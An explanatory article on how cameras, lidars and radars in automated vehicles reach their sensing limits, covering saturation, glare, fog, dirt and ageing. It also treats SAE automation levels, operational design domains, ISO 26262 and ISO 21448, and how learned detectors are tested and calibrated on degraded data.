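# Learned perception at the limits of its sensors, and the operational design domain

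## What a sensor limit and an operational design domain are

Automated vehicles measure the road with cameras, radars (which send out radio waves and pick up the echoes) and lidars (which do the same with laser light). Software then uses the measurements to identify objects, estimate distances and find free space. This is called learned perception when the software, usually a neural network, has learned to do it from examples. Every sensor has conditions in which its data no longer contain the information the software needs. Vehicle makers respond partly by using better sensors and partly by stating in advance the conditions in which a system may drive, which are called its operational design domain (ODD).

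When a car drives west on a clear evening with the sun a few degrees above the road, the forward camera behind its windscreen points almost straight at the sun. Each pixel converts light into electric charge, which the camera converts into a number. In an ordinary eight-bit image the highest number is 255, so a pixel with just enough light to reach 255 gives the same reading as a pixel with ten times as much. This effect is called saturation. The image saturates in a patch around the sun, and light scattered in the lens and windscreen washes out the contrast well beyond it. If a pedestrian's outline falls inside the saturated patch, no later processing of that frame can recover it, because the pixels covering her and the sky hold the same number.

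The network maps arrays of numbers to objects, and it computes an output for this frame as it would for any other. It may give the pedestrian a low score, classify her as something else, or output nothing at her position. If it outputs nothing, the planning software, which chooses speed and path, receives the same input as it would for an empty road. No component has malfunctioned, but the car does not brake for her, and at 90 km/h it covers 25 metres every second.

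### The driving task, the levels and the ODD

Engineers and regulators take most of their vocabulary here from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. SAE defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions for which a maker has specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain road or traffic features. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to drive only on a military base, only in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. All the conditions must hold at once, so a feature on the right road at the right hour is still outside its ODD if the rain is too heavy. SAE notes that makers may also set an ODD for business reasons, so its boundary may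 not match the limits of the sensors.

The dynamic driving task is all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. Fallback is the response when the system can no longer operate as designed. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The levels of automation divide these tasks between the person and the system.

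| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

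SAE uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, the person behind the wheel may stop supervising but must remain receptive to a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. Even a Level 5 system has limits, and would pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm that no human driver could manage.

The manufacturer assigns a level as a statement of intent, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish it from outside. The newest edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September. It describes the levels more plainly and adds a notice that the document is not a safety standard. J3016 allocates roles but doesn't cover how well a person or system performs them.

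Level 3 ODDs have been narrow. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the systems that Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. The permitted speeds recently increased, and Mercedes reached 95 km/h. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a feature that regularly deactivated. BMW is dropping its version from this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. High cost, weak demand and slow regulation all played a part, but the episode also shows that a maker that excludes every condition that troubles the sensors can end up with a product few people want.

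### Fault, functional insufficiency and ODD exit

A fault is a defect or breakage in a component, such as a camera chip, a cable or a line of code. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, addresses faults and aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first list the hazards, then rate each one for severity, exposure (how probable the situation is) and controllability (how easily people can avert the harm). The combined ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, in which a life-threatening failure in a common situation rates B if people can easily control it and D if they can hardly control it. Hazards that rate below A receive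 the label QM, for quality management, instead of an integrity level.

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe as long as it works. The low sun is a case where that assumption fails. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, which BSI's *Driving safety forward* describes as hazardous behaviour in the absence of faults. ISO (2022) calls this subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The central term is functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in the specification or performance of a system that has no fault. A triggering condition is the circumstance in a scene that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The causes that ISO lists include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and it singles out machine learning as a technology for which these matter.

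ISO separates sensor limits from faults because they require different measures, though it accepts that a camera's inability to cope with the sun could be described as a design fault present in every unit. For example, a second camera of the same type helps if one camera breaks, but not when low sun saturates both.

An ODD exit occurs when conditions move outside those for which the maker designed the system, even if the system has no fault or weakness. SAE notes that some conditions change rapidly, and that a passing change is not necessarily an exit, since the ADS determines when the change calls for fallback. Its example is a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system uses a digital map or follows the car ahead, and keeps driving. When they later fade for longer, it asks the user to take over.

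Four everyday events show how far the categories carry.

Sun glare is a case of a functional insufficiency with a triggering condition if the ODD includes clear evenings. The camera is working properly, but the scene is difficult. If the maker has excluded driving towards the sun when it is below a certain angle, the glare also means the vehicle has left its ODD.

A dead pixel row is a fault, which ISO 26262 covers. But if the camera's specification tolerates one dead row and the network fails to detect a pedestrian because of it, the camera still meets its specification. The weakness is then the network's inability to handle a small variation in its input, which ISO 21448 covers.

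A vehicle that enters fog thicker than the limit stated in its operational design domain (ODD) has, by definition, left the ODD. If the system misjudges the fog and keeps driving, there is also a functional insufficiency.

**Mud on the lens** is hard to classify, because the electronics work and the weather may be ordinary. ISO gives a similar example, a sensor blocked by ice, and says it can lead to hazardous behaviour and requires a response. This suggests treating the mud as a triggering condition. SAE defines a system failure as a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. A lens that stays dirty has that effect, though it is debatable whether dirt is a malfunction. If the mud is there because the washer pump has failed, the event clearly includes a fault.

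### Why the label decides who must act

Under SAE's 2021 text, only a system failure or an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) triggers fallback. Glare inside the ODD is neither, and what happens next depends on the level of driving automation.

At Level 2, the driver supervises the feature and is supposed to correct its lapses. SAE expressly excludes a driver-support feature's transient lapses from the term "system failure" when they stem from inherent design limitations, so a feature that loses the lane for two seconds in the sun has not failed in SAE's sense. In ISO's example of how this arrangement can go wrong, harm requires an insufficiency in the road sensing, an inattentive driver, and a driver-monitoring camera that misses the inattention because of its own insufficiency. Each of the two insufficiencies needs its own triggering condition.

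At Level 3 the user may be reading while the ADS performs the whole driving task. Unless someone can identify a failure or an exit from the operational design domain, the two triggers give no one else a reason to intervene. ISO's broader definition of fallback also counts the detection of a functional insufficiency, or of potentially hazardous behaviour, as a trigger. That closes the gap in the definition, but it doesn't help when an insufficiency goes undetected, as with the pedestrian in the saturated patch. At Level 4 the system must also manage the fallback, without relying on anyone in the car.

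The label also affects what happens next. After a fault, the car goes to the workshop or the part goes back to its supplier. For a functional insufficiency, the remedies in ISO's standard include modifying the system, restricting the function and handing over authority, which are all the developer's job. After an ODD exit, investigators will want to know whether the system detected the boundary and responded in time.

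A maker can turn a weakness of its product into a condition of use by excluding low sun from the ODD. At Level 2 this adds little work for the system, because SAE leaves it to the driver to decide whether using the feature is appropriate, and the definition of the level doesn't require the feature to switch off at the ODD boundary. Level 3 and 4 features have to monitor and enforce their own ODD limits, so the system must be able to recognise a low sun. The manufacturer is also liable while a Level 3 system drives, as S&P Global points out, so the choice of label has legal consequences.

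### Conditions in the world, failures in the input

An ODD describes external conditions such as motorways, daylight, rainfall, and perhaps visibility in metres. The network receives only pixel values or radar and lidar returns, and it fails when those values differ too much from the ones it has learned to handle or no longer distinguish a pedestrian from the background. The conditions in the ODD correspond only loosely to these inputs. For example, two identical cars can drive under the same evening sun, well inside the same ODD, while a film of grease on one windscreen spreads the glare across half the camera image. ISO mentions the optical properties of the windscreen for this sort of reason. A camera can also saturate when the car leaves a tunnel at noon in fine weather.

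The obvious remedy is to have the system check whether it is still within its ODD. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, an introduction from the German research organisation, calls for continuously comparing actual conditions with the ODD, and argues that a predefined fallback can handle an exit safely when the system reliably detects it. *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), from DGITM, the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport, requires the ODD's descriptors to be measurable and observable by the system, or failing that by equipment outside the vehicle. It acknowledges, however, that recognising the boundary unambiguously depends on perception working normally, which it may not do when a component fails or when fog, rain or brightness changes visibility. An ODD for a camera most needs to name these visibility conditions, but they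 often degrade the sensor that should measure them.

DGITM also points out that if every descriptor must be observable, as its rule requires, the ODD has to leave out any attribute that the system cannot detect. A maker who follows the rule strictly gets a boundary that the system can check, but has no way to record the limits that the system cannot check.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm use a Level 2 feature for hands-off motorway driving to illustrate what can happen when a system misjudges its boundary. The perception software checks lane markings and road geometry before it lets the driver let go of the wheel. If it wrongly finds the conditions satisfied, the driver lets go where the car still needs steering. Under ISO 26262, they rate this unintended activation QM because a Level 2 driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, they find a hazard with severe but probably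 survivable injuries, and they call for further measures after assuming that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level. The example is hypothetical and includes no measurements, but it illustrates that a harmless rating for faults is little evidence of safety when a working system misreads its surroundings.

They recommend setting the check so that it errs towards refusing, and comparing sensors of different kinds. How much the comparison helps depends on the scene. Comparing a camera with radar helps in low sun, which doesn't affect radar echoes, but comparing a camera with lidar helps less in dense fog, which shortens the range of both.

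## Finding where a sensor stops carrying information

Engineers can find most sensor limits before building a network, using a test bench, a fog chamber or a short calculation. They work out how the reading depends on the light or echo the sensor receives, then look for the point where a change in the scene no longer changes the reading, or changes it by less than the noise.

### The camera as a clipped, noisy measurement

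During an exposure, light frees electrons inside each pixel, which holds them until the camera reads it out. Suppose the light on one pixel frees E electrons per second and the exposure lasts t seconds. The pixel collects N electrons, a number that averages E × t but varies from frame to frame because photons arrive at random. It can hold at most Q electrons, its full well. Readout adds a small random error n, the read noise, and an eight-bit converter turns the result into a whole number:

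reading = 255 × (min(N, Q) + n) / Q, rounded, and cut off at 0 and 255

A pixel with a full well of 10,000 electrons and an exposure of one millisecond reads 255 for any light that frees more than 10 million electrons per second. If light from a pedestrian's pale coat frees 11 million per second and light from the sky behind her frees 40 million, both read 255, and software cannot use those pixels to tell the coat from the sky. A network might still infer the pedestrian from an earlier frame, or from her legs if they are below the bright patch.

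A shorter exposure would have kept her easily distinguishable from the sky. At 0.2 milliseconds, the coat gives 2,200 electrons and the sky 8,000. But a dark kerb that frees 10,000 electrons per second now gives only two, which is less than a typical read noise of 2.5. As *High Dynamic Range SLAM with Map-Aware Exposure Time Control* (2018) explains for a mapping system that sets its own exposure times, changing the exposure shifts the range of light that a camera can measure but doesn't change the ratio between the brightest and darkest levels in that range.

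A sensor's limit in the dark is called the absolute sensitivity threshold. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) defines it as the number of photons at which the signal equals the noise. With a read noise of 2.5 electrons, and counting the randomness of the light itself, the two are equal at about three electrons. A pixel that converts 70% of photons into electrons, a rate the paper describes as common, needs a little over four photons to produce that signal.

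At the bright end of a sensor's range, low noise can mean that the pixels are saturated. In repeated photographs of a constant light, saturated pixels look cleanest because they return 255 every time, so a health check that treats low noise as a good sign would pass a saturated camera. *HDR Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020), which deals with sensors that count single photons, avoids this problem with an exposure-referred signal-to-noise ratio. This is the exposure multiplied by the slope of the average reading against exposure, divided by the spread of the readings. At saturation the slope falls to zero, and so does the ratio. The camera's usable range is the set of exposures for which the ratio exceeds one.

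### Dynamic range and the sun

Dynamic range is the ratio between the strongest and the weakest light that a sensor can measure at one exposure setting. Engineers usually state it in decibels, where every 20 dB is a factor of ten. *A Method to Achieve High Dynamic Range in a CMOS Image Sensor* (2022) gives the formula

dynamic range = 20 × log₁₀ [ (Q − D) / √(r² + D) ]

where r is the read noise and D is the number of electrons that heat, rather than light, frees during the exposure. If D is negligible, a full well of 10,000 and a read noise of 2.5 give a ratio of 4,000, or about 72 dB. In a hot camera where D reaches 10 electrons, the same sensor manages about 68 dB. Nearly all of that loss is at the dark end.

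Textbook values for daylight show that this range is far too small to cover the sun. The sun's disc, high in a clear sky, has a luminance of about 1.6 billion candelas per square metre. A dark coat that reflects 5% of the light in open shade, where the illumination is perhaps 10,000 lux, has a luminance of about 160. The ratio between them is ten million, or 140 dB, which is 2,500 times the ratio the sensor can cover. A setting sun is much dimmer, by an amount that depends on the haze, so the ratio in a real evening scene could be much smaller. A white van in full sunlight is only about 160 times as bright as the coat, or 44 dB. Ordinary daylight therefore fits within a modest camera's range, but the sun and its mirror-like reflections exceed it.

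Many automotive cameras therefore combine several exposures. If the shortest lasts a thousandth as long as the longest, the combined range grows by 60 dB, and the 72 dB sensor reaches 132 dB. The drawback is noise in the middle of the range. If the camera uses only those two exposures, a pixel slightly too bright for the long one collects only about 10 electrons in the short one, where the signal is 2.5 times the noise. For a pixel just dim enough to use the long exposure, the signal is about 100 times the noise. Adding intermediate exposures makes this drop smaller.

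*A megapixel time-gated SPAD image sensor for 2D and 3D imaging applications* (2019) measured this trade-off in a photon-counting sensor. Splitting the same total exposure time into two parts raised the dynamic range from 96.3 to 108.1 dB but lowered the best signal-to-noise ratio from 33.3 to 30.5 dB. The merging software also matters. *Exposure-Referred Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Digital Image Sensors* (2021) combined four exposures of a static scene, and weighting them by the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio made the merged image saturate sooner than necessary. The example used a sensor with a very small full well, and the effect shrinks as the full well grows.

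Motion and flickering lights cause two more problems on roads. When a camera takes its exposures one after another, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second moves 5 cm in the ten milliseconds that might separate them, so her edges don't line up. LED lamps often flash too quickly for people to notice, and a very short exposure can fall entirely in the dark part of the cycle, so a lit traffic signal appears to be off. Longer exposures avoid the flicker but saturate at lower light levels.

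### Glare and fog

Sunlight scattered in the lens and windscreen, called veiling glare, can hide a pedestrian without saturating any pixels. It adds roughly the same amount of light to every pixel in a region.

Suppose the road behind a pedestrian gives 400 electrons and her clothes give 200, a contrast of 50%. The noise is about 20 electrons, so the difference is ten times the noise. If scattered light adds 8,000 electrons to both, the contrast falls to 200 in 8,400, or 2.4%. Software can subtract a known offset, which will make the picture look better, but the random variation in the stray light remains. The noise is now about 92 electrons, so the difference is only about twice the noise. In an eight-bit image, she and the road are five levels apart. Counting pixels at 255 would not reveal the problem, because neither she nor the road is saturated.

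Fog also adds light, and it removes some of the object's own. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenes, apply the standard model pixel by pixel:

observed light = J × exp(−βd) + A × (1 − exp(−βd))

J is the light from the object in clear air, A is the light from the fog, d is the distance, and β is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which fog removes light per metre. Fog multiplies the contrast between an object and its background by exp(−βd). Visibility is by convention the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is ln 20, or about 3, divided by the visibility. When visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, and the remaining contrast is 41% at 30 metres, 17% at 60 metres and 5% at 100 metres.

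Whether 17% is enough depends on the noise. If the pedestrian's contrast in clear air is 50%, about 8% remains at 60 metres. Against a background of 5,000 electrons, that is a difference of about 410 electrons, nearly six times the noise in one pixel. At 100 metres the difference is less than twice the noise, though if the pedestrian covers many pixels, the software can average over them. The sensor still carries usable information at 60 metres in this fog, but a network trained only on clear images may fail there. That failure would be a limit of the model and needs its own tests.

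The word "fog" also covers a wide range of conditions. According to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), meteorologists use the word for visibility of up to 1,000 metres, while a French road standard sets the limit at 400 metres.

### Lidar

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the fog multiplies the return from a target at distance R by exp(−2αR), where α is the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength. If α is 0.03 per metre, a target at 60 metres returns about 3% of the light it would return in clear air.

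Visibility is mostly a reasonable guide to how much lidar light a fog removes. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, cite a laboratory experiment in which the loss hardly depended on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres when visibility was below 500 metres, although the chamber was very small. But visibility alone doesn't fully describe a fog for a lidar, because droplet size also matters. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculates both the loss and the backscatter at 905 nanometres, a common lidar wavelength, from the distribution of droplet sizes. Moving to 1,550 nanometres doesn't clearly help. Water absorbs more at that wavelength, and a review in *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) mentions tests in which a 905-nanometre module measured up to 60% further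 in fog than one at about 1,500. Those tests compared whole modules, so laser power and detector quality may account for part of the gap.

Bijelic and his colleagues at the carmaker Daimler put four lidars, all at 905 nanometres, in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand. A person held reflective panels on a pole and moved them away from the sensors until the last lidar point on each panel disappeared. When visibility was below 40 metres, even a panel that reflected 90% of the light disappeared at well under 25 metres. The researchers regard this distance as an upper bound, because the panels got wet and wet surfaces can reflect more strongly towards the sensor.

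A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. Two of the sensors, made by Velodyne, have a stated range of 120 metres for a bright target in clear air. Assume that the echo only just exceeds the noise at that distance. Since the echo weakens with the square of distance, the sensor loses the target in fog at the R for which

exp(−2αR) × (120 / R)² = 1

R is about 22 metres at a visibility of 40 metres, and about 38 metres at a visibility of 100 metres. The sensors in the chamber are old, and newer ones reach further in clear air. But fog weakens the signal exponentially with distance, so extra power adds little range in fog. Doubling the clear-air range to 240 metres raises R at 100-metre visibility only from 38 to about 51 metres.

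Fog also reflects laser light back to the sensor. Bijelic and colleagues found a cloud of false points around the car, dense enough that the nearest distances contained more points in fog than in clear air. A total point count can therefore hide the loss of everything further away. Panwar and colleagues simulate this effect by replacing a target's point with a nearer one wherever the echo from the droplets is stronger than the weakened echo from the target. Raindrops can cause similar false short distances.

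The clutter may also have kept the sensors from raising their laser power further. The Velodyne units set their power automatically and averaged level 5 of 7 in the fog, although a higher level would have reached further. The researchers suspect that the sensor stops raising its power once it receives any echo. Using the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest, and tuning the noise threshold, extended the range by a few metres.

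Too much returned light also causes errors. Road signs and number plates contain retroreflectors, which send light straight back to its source, and their echo can be hundreds of times stronger than that of a matt surface at the same distance. The receiver saturates much as a pixel does, and the clipped pulse has no clear peak, which can shift the measured distance. Light scattered inside the sensor can also produce a halo of false points around the sign. High laser power helps most in dense fog, but Bijelic and colleagues found that it made the detector prone to oversaturation in clear conditions and light fog. Other objects reflect far less light. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, a pedestrian dummy and a car without its number plate both measured between 0 and 35 on the sensor's reflectivity scale of 0 to 255.

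### Radar

Fog barely affects radar. Most current automotive radars operate at 77 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets measure 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres, far too small to scatter the radar waves much, so Panwar and colleagues left the radar data in their foggy scenes unchanged.

Radar can also be limited by interference, when transmissions from another car's radar enter the receiver along with the true echoes. Interference usually raises the background noise, which hides weak reflectors such as pedestrians first. If the two signals are similar enough, it can also create a false target. Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, distinguish interference, which mainly adds noise, from blockage, which weakens the signal, for sensors in general.

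Blockage is easy to overlook because most radars sit behind a bumper or grille. Plastic that would block a camera's view lets radar through, but ice, packed dirt, a film of water or a poor repair can weaken the signal considerably. The echo from a target weakens with the fourth power of its distance, so a blockage that reduces the echo by 12 dB, to about a sixteenth, halves the detection range.

### Dirt, damage and age: the Virginia Tech tests

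Stowe and his colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute did their study for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. They studied dirt and damage that stay on a car for months or years, and left out weather. For cameras and lidars, they prepared acrylic sheets with silicone sealant (for tree sap), sandblasting (for pitted glass), shellac, tint, or a film of vapour deposits. For radars, they used plastic panels with road tar, epoxy, steel-reinforced epoxy, spruce needles, or body filler over aluminium mesh, to imitate grime behind a bumper or a bad repair. They made most of these in three strengths.

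They then mounted four lidars, four radars and two cameras on one car and drove it behind a second car, or in a slalom towards the second car while that was parked. They measured the true distance between the cars with satellite positioning accurate to about 10 cm. They analysed data from only one of the cameras, which outputs detected objects rather than images.

Heavy sandblasting affected lidar the most. At 13 metres, the number of points that a 128-beam sensor returned from the other car fell from 2,050 to 62, and their mean intensity fell from 24.1 to 4.9. On a solid-state lidar at the same distance, light tint cut the points from 495 to 172. The effect of sealant did not increase steadily with thickness. The count fell to 428 with a thin layer, 454 with a medium one, and 303 with a thick one.

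Radar performance degraded more at 24 GHz than at 77 GHz. The holes in the mesh were 3 to 4 millimetres across, about the wavelength at 77 GHz but much smaller than the 12.5 millimetre wavelength at 24 GHz. For one 24 GHz radar, a medium layer of filler and mesh lowered the average echo strength by about 12 dB, while a light layer of spruce needles raised it by about 14 dB. The researchers think such rises occur because weak reflections are lost, leaving only strong ones in the average. Degradation changed echo strength more than measured position, so a radar can report the correct position of a car that it is about to stop detecting.

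Shellac stopped the camera from identifying the other car at all in nine runs, which included every shellac strength in three of the four driving tests. Most other treatments didn't change the camera's maximum range.

Some of the limits were unrelated to dirt. One 24 GHz radar never tracked the parked car in the faster slalom, even with nothing in front of the sensor, although its manufacturer specifies a range of more than 75 metres. The range in a data sheet may hold only for certain movements of the car and its target.

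The study probably understates the loss for two reasons. The researchers dropped the pedestrian dummy after the early stationary tests because its lidar echo was so weak, and a weakened sensor would tend to lose such targets first. They also used the other car's known position to decide which lidar and radar points belonged to it, which a vehicle on the road couldn't do.

Whole cars responded less predictably than their sensors. The team drove three production cars at 25 mph towards a stationary soft target, with a degraded panel in front of the radar and the camera clear. On one car, collision warning and automatic braking both failed in six of 14 degraded runs. The other two cars warned and braked in all 15 degraded runs. All three combined camera and radar data, so the difference may lie in how much each relied on the strength of the radar echo. Adaptive cruise control kept working on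 every car.

In lane tests at 35 mph, one car with a clean camera failed to detect the dashed yellow line on its left about 60% of the time. On another car, the thickest coat of shellac did less harm than the thinner coats, perhaps because it contained fewer air bubbles. Each condition was run only once, so small differences between treatments mean little. But the same irregular pattern appears in lidar, radar and whole cars, so it is risky to test only the worst case and assume that milder ones are safe.

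Sensors also degrade slowly with age. Stowe and colleagues cite a supplier's specification that gives some long-range radars a life of 10,000 hours or ten years, while the average light vehicle in the United States was 12.1 years old in 2021. Lenses cloud, covers yellow and contacts corrode. Mountings can also loosen and readings can drift, producing plenty of data with errors that calibration has to address.

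A network receives only the sensor's data, so engineers need to know how each cause of degradation appears in that data. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) sorts 22 sources of camera degradation by whether they change the brightness of pixels, their position, or both. The paper proposes this framework without experiments. Sorting by effect applies equally to lidar and radar.

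| Limit | Cause | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: saturation | Light fills the pixel's full well | Flat patch at the maximum value, with almost no noise |
| Camera: darkness | Signal falls below read noise | Grainy values near zero that change from frame to frame |
| Camera: veiling glare | Lens and windscreen scatter bright light | Raised dark values and low contrast, often without saturation |
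| Camera: fog | Droplets remove the object's light and add their own | Contrast that falls with distance |
| Camera: dirt or scratches | Material blocks or bends light | Dark, blurred or distorted area that stays put while the scene moves |
| Lidar: fog or rain | Droplets weaken the echo and reflect the pulse | False points close to the car, missing points further away |
| Lidar: retroreflector | Strong echo saturates the receiver | Maximum intensity, shifted distance, halo of false points |
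| Lidar: dirty or pitted cover | Surface scatters or absorbs the pulse | Fewer points from the same target, usually with lower intensity |
| Radar: interference | Another radar transmits on the same frequencies | Higher background noise, missing weak targets, occasional false ones |
| Radar: blockage | Water, ice, grime or repair material covers the sensor | Usually fewer returns and altered echo strength, often with correct positions |
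| Any sensor: ageing | Parts cloud, corrode or wear | Slow loss of signal, rising noise or dropouts |

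## Testing a learned model on saturated, obscured and missing data

A neural network has no built-in way to reject an input. It multiplies and adds whatever numbers arrive, and its last layer always produces scores. In a simple image classifier, that layer turns a raw value z for each class into shares that add up to one:

share of class i = exp(zᵢ) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

If the only classes are "car" and "pedestrian", and the raw value for "pedestrian" is 2 higher than the value for "car", "pedestrian" gets a score of 88%. If it is 4 higher, the score is 98%. The formula works the same way when the image contains neither, so even an image made up entirely of 255s gets a top-scoring class. Developers train the network by adjusting its weights until the scores are right on the training images. Training leaves the scores more or less unconstrained on very different images, so they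 can be high.

Driving systems mostly use detectors, which score many candidate boxes in an image and discard those below a threshold. A detector can therefore output nothing at all, and it can miss the pedestrian in the saturated patch because every box around her scores below the threshold. Detectors attach a confidence to each object they output, but usually not to areas where they output no object.

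A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a paper on detectors in unfamiliar conditions, gives the example of detections scored 0.8 that are correct about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Engineers group the detections by score, take the gap between the average score and the fraction correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes in clear weather, all scored 0.8, and 800 are correct, so the error is zero. In fog it outputs 400 boxes, all scored 0.7, and 200 are correct, so the error is 0.2. The fog may also have hidden several hundred road users who got no box. The calculation leaves them out, so a detector can be well calibrated and still miss most road users.

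Networks can become less confident when an image is damaged, but their confidence doesn't fall enough to match the increase in errors. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared how classifiers reacted to damaged images and to unfamiliar varieties of a familiar class, with the loss of accuracy held equal. Damage lowered average confidence by 17.3 percentage points, and unfamiliar varieties lowered it by 9.9. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested calibration methods on damaged versions of a standard set of small images. Calibration error rose steadily with the severity of the damage for every method tested.

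The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw values by one constant. With a constant of 2, the 98% in the example above becomes 88%, and the order of the classes stays the same. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) notes that the method cannot create a signal where none exists. The same limit applies to detectors. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues on street scenes with added fog. A correction fitted to the scores improved calibration, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another, and most of its errors were missed objects. Both teams had set their thresholds on data like the training data, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions.

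### Which errors are silent

An error is silent if the output looks the same as it would in normal operation. Some kinds of error come closer to this than others.

| Error | What the planning software receives | Does the output reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The same as for an empty road | No |
| False object | A box where nothing stands | Sometimes, if the box flickers or moves impossibly |
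| Lost track | An object that disappears while it should be in view | Usually, if the software keeps a history |
| Wrong distance | A normal box in the wrong place | Rarely, if the error changes smoothly |

False objects tend to get noticed because the car brakes for no reason and someone complains. A lost track is also noticeable in principle, because a cyclist 20 metres ahead cannot vanish. Tracking software links an object's boxes from one frame to the next and extrapolates across short gaps before deleting the object. But if the detector misses an object from the start, the software never creates a track whose loss could reveal the error.

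Distance errors get less attention than they deserve. A detector's score is usually the estimated probability that an object of that class is present, so a box with a score of 0.95 can still be 10 metres too far away. A model using a single camera estimates distance largely from an object's apparent size and the point where it meets the road. Dirt on the lens that hides a car's wheels can therefore shift the estimate, and a gradual shift looks like ordinary motion.

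Severe degradation can also weaken checks based on the detector's own output. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) points out that such checks assume meaningful detections are present, but these may disappear or become unstable when the image is worst.

### Building the test

Engineers start by listing the conditions to test. Shahbeigi and colleagues give each of their 22 causes of camera degradation a few states, such as normal, low and high for lens scratches. They sort the causes into five groups and estimate that these contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 possible combinations. Crossing all five groups would produce about 80 million combinations, too many to test, so a team has to choose which combinations across groups matter. Each row of the resulting table of combinations becomes part of a written requirement. In the paper's example, the detector must identify pedestrians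 on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away, under all the conditions listed.

Defining a "low" scratch as one that the perception software can tolerate assumes the result of the test. It is safer to define severity by something measurable, such as visibility in metres, light in lux, or the share of the lens covered. Results in those units can later go into the operational design domain.

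Engineers then produce the data by recording real conditions or altering clean recordings. Altered recordings let them compare the same scene with and without the damage. *Autoregressive High-Order Finite Difference Modulo Imaging* (2025) does this for saturation, running a detector on images from the driving dataset KITTI at several saturation levels. The simplest way to imitate saturation is to multiply the pixel values and cut them off at 255. But this leaves out stray light in the lens and windscreen, and any highlight already clipped in the recording stays clipped. A team with access to raw sensor data can model the exposure instead.

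Engineers then plot performance against severity. Most researchers measure performance by average precision. They rank all the detections of a class by score, calculate the share that is correct (precision) at each share of real objects found (recall), and average the precision over the recall levels. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. It is useful for comparing models, but it averages over score thresholds, and a car on the road uses only one. A safety test also needs the calibration error and the miss rate at that threshold, broken down by distance.

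On the finished curve, engineers look for the knee, the severity at which performance starts to fall steeply. The test levels have to be close together around it. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors in simulated fog with visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres. Performance held up at 300 and 150 metres but dropped sharply at 50, so the knee lies between 150 and 50 metres. The formula for contrast in fog gives a plausible reason. An object 60 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast when visibility is 300 metres, 30% at 150 metres, and less than 3% at 50 metres. Setting a visibility limit from this test would require several more levels between 150 and 50 metres.

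### Benchmarks for damaged data

The practice of testing at graded severities comes largely from ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog, altered brightness and compression, to ordinary photographs at five severities each. According to *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), tests on this and similar benchmarks show that models with high accuracy on clean images can lose much of it under common kinds of damage. These models only classify photographs, though, and don't locate objects or use lidar.

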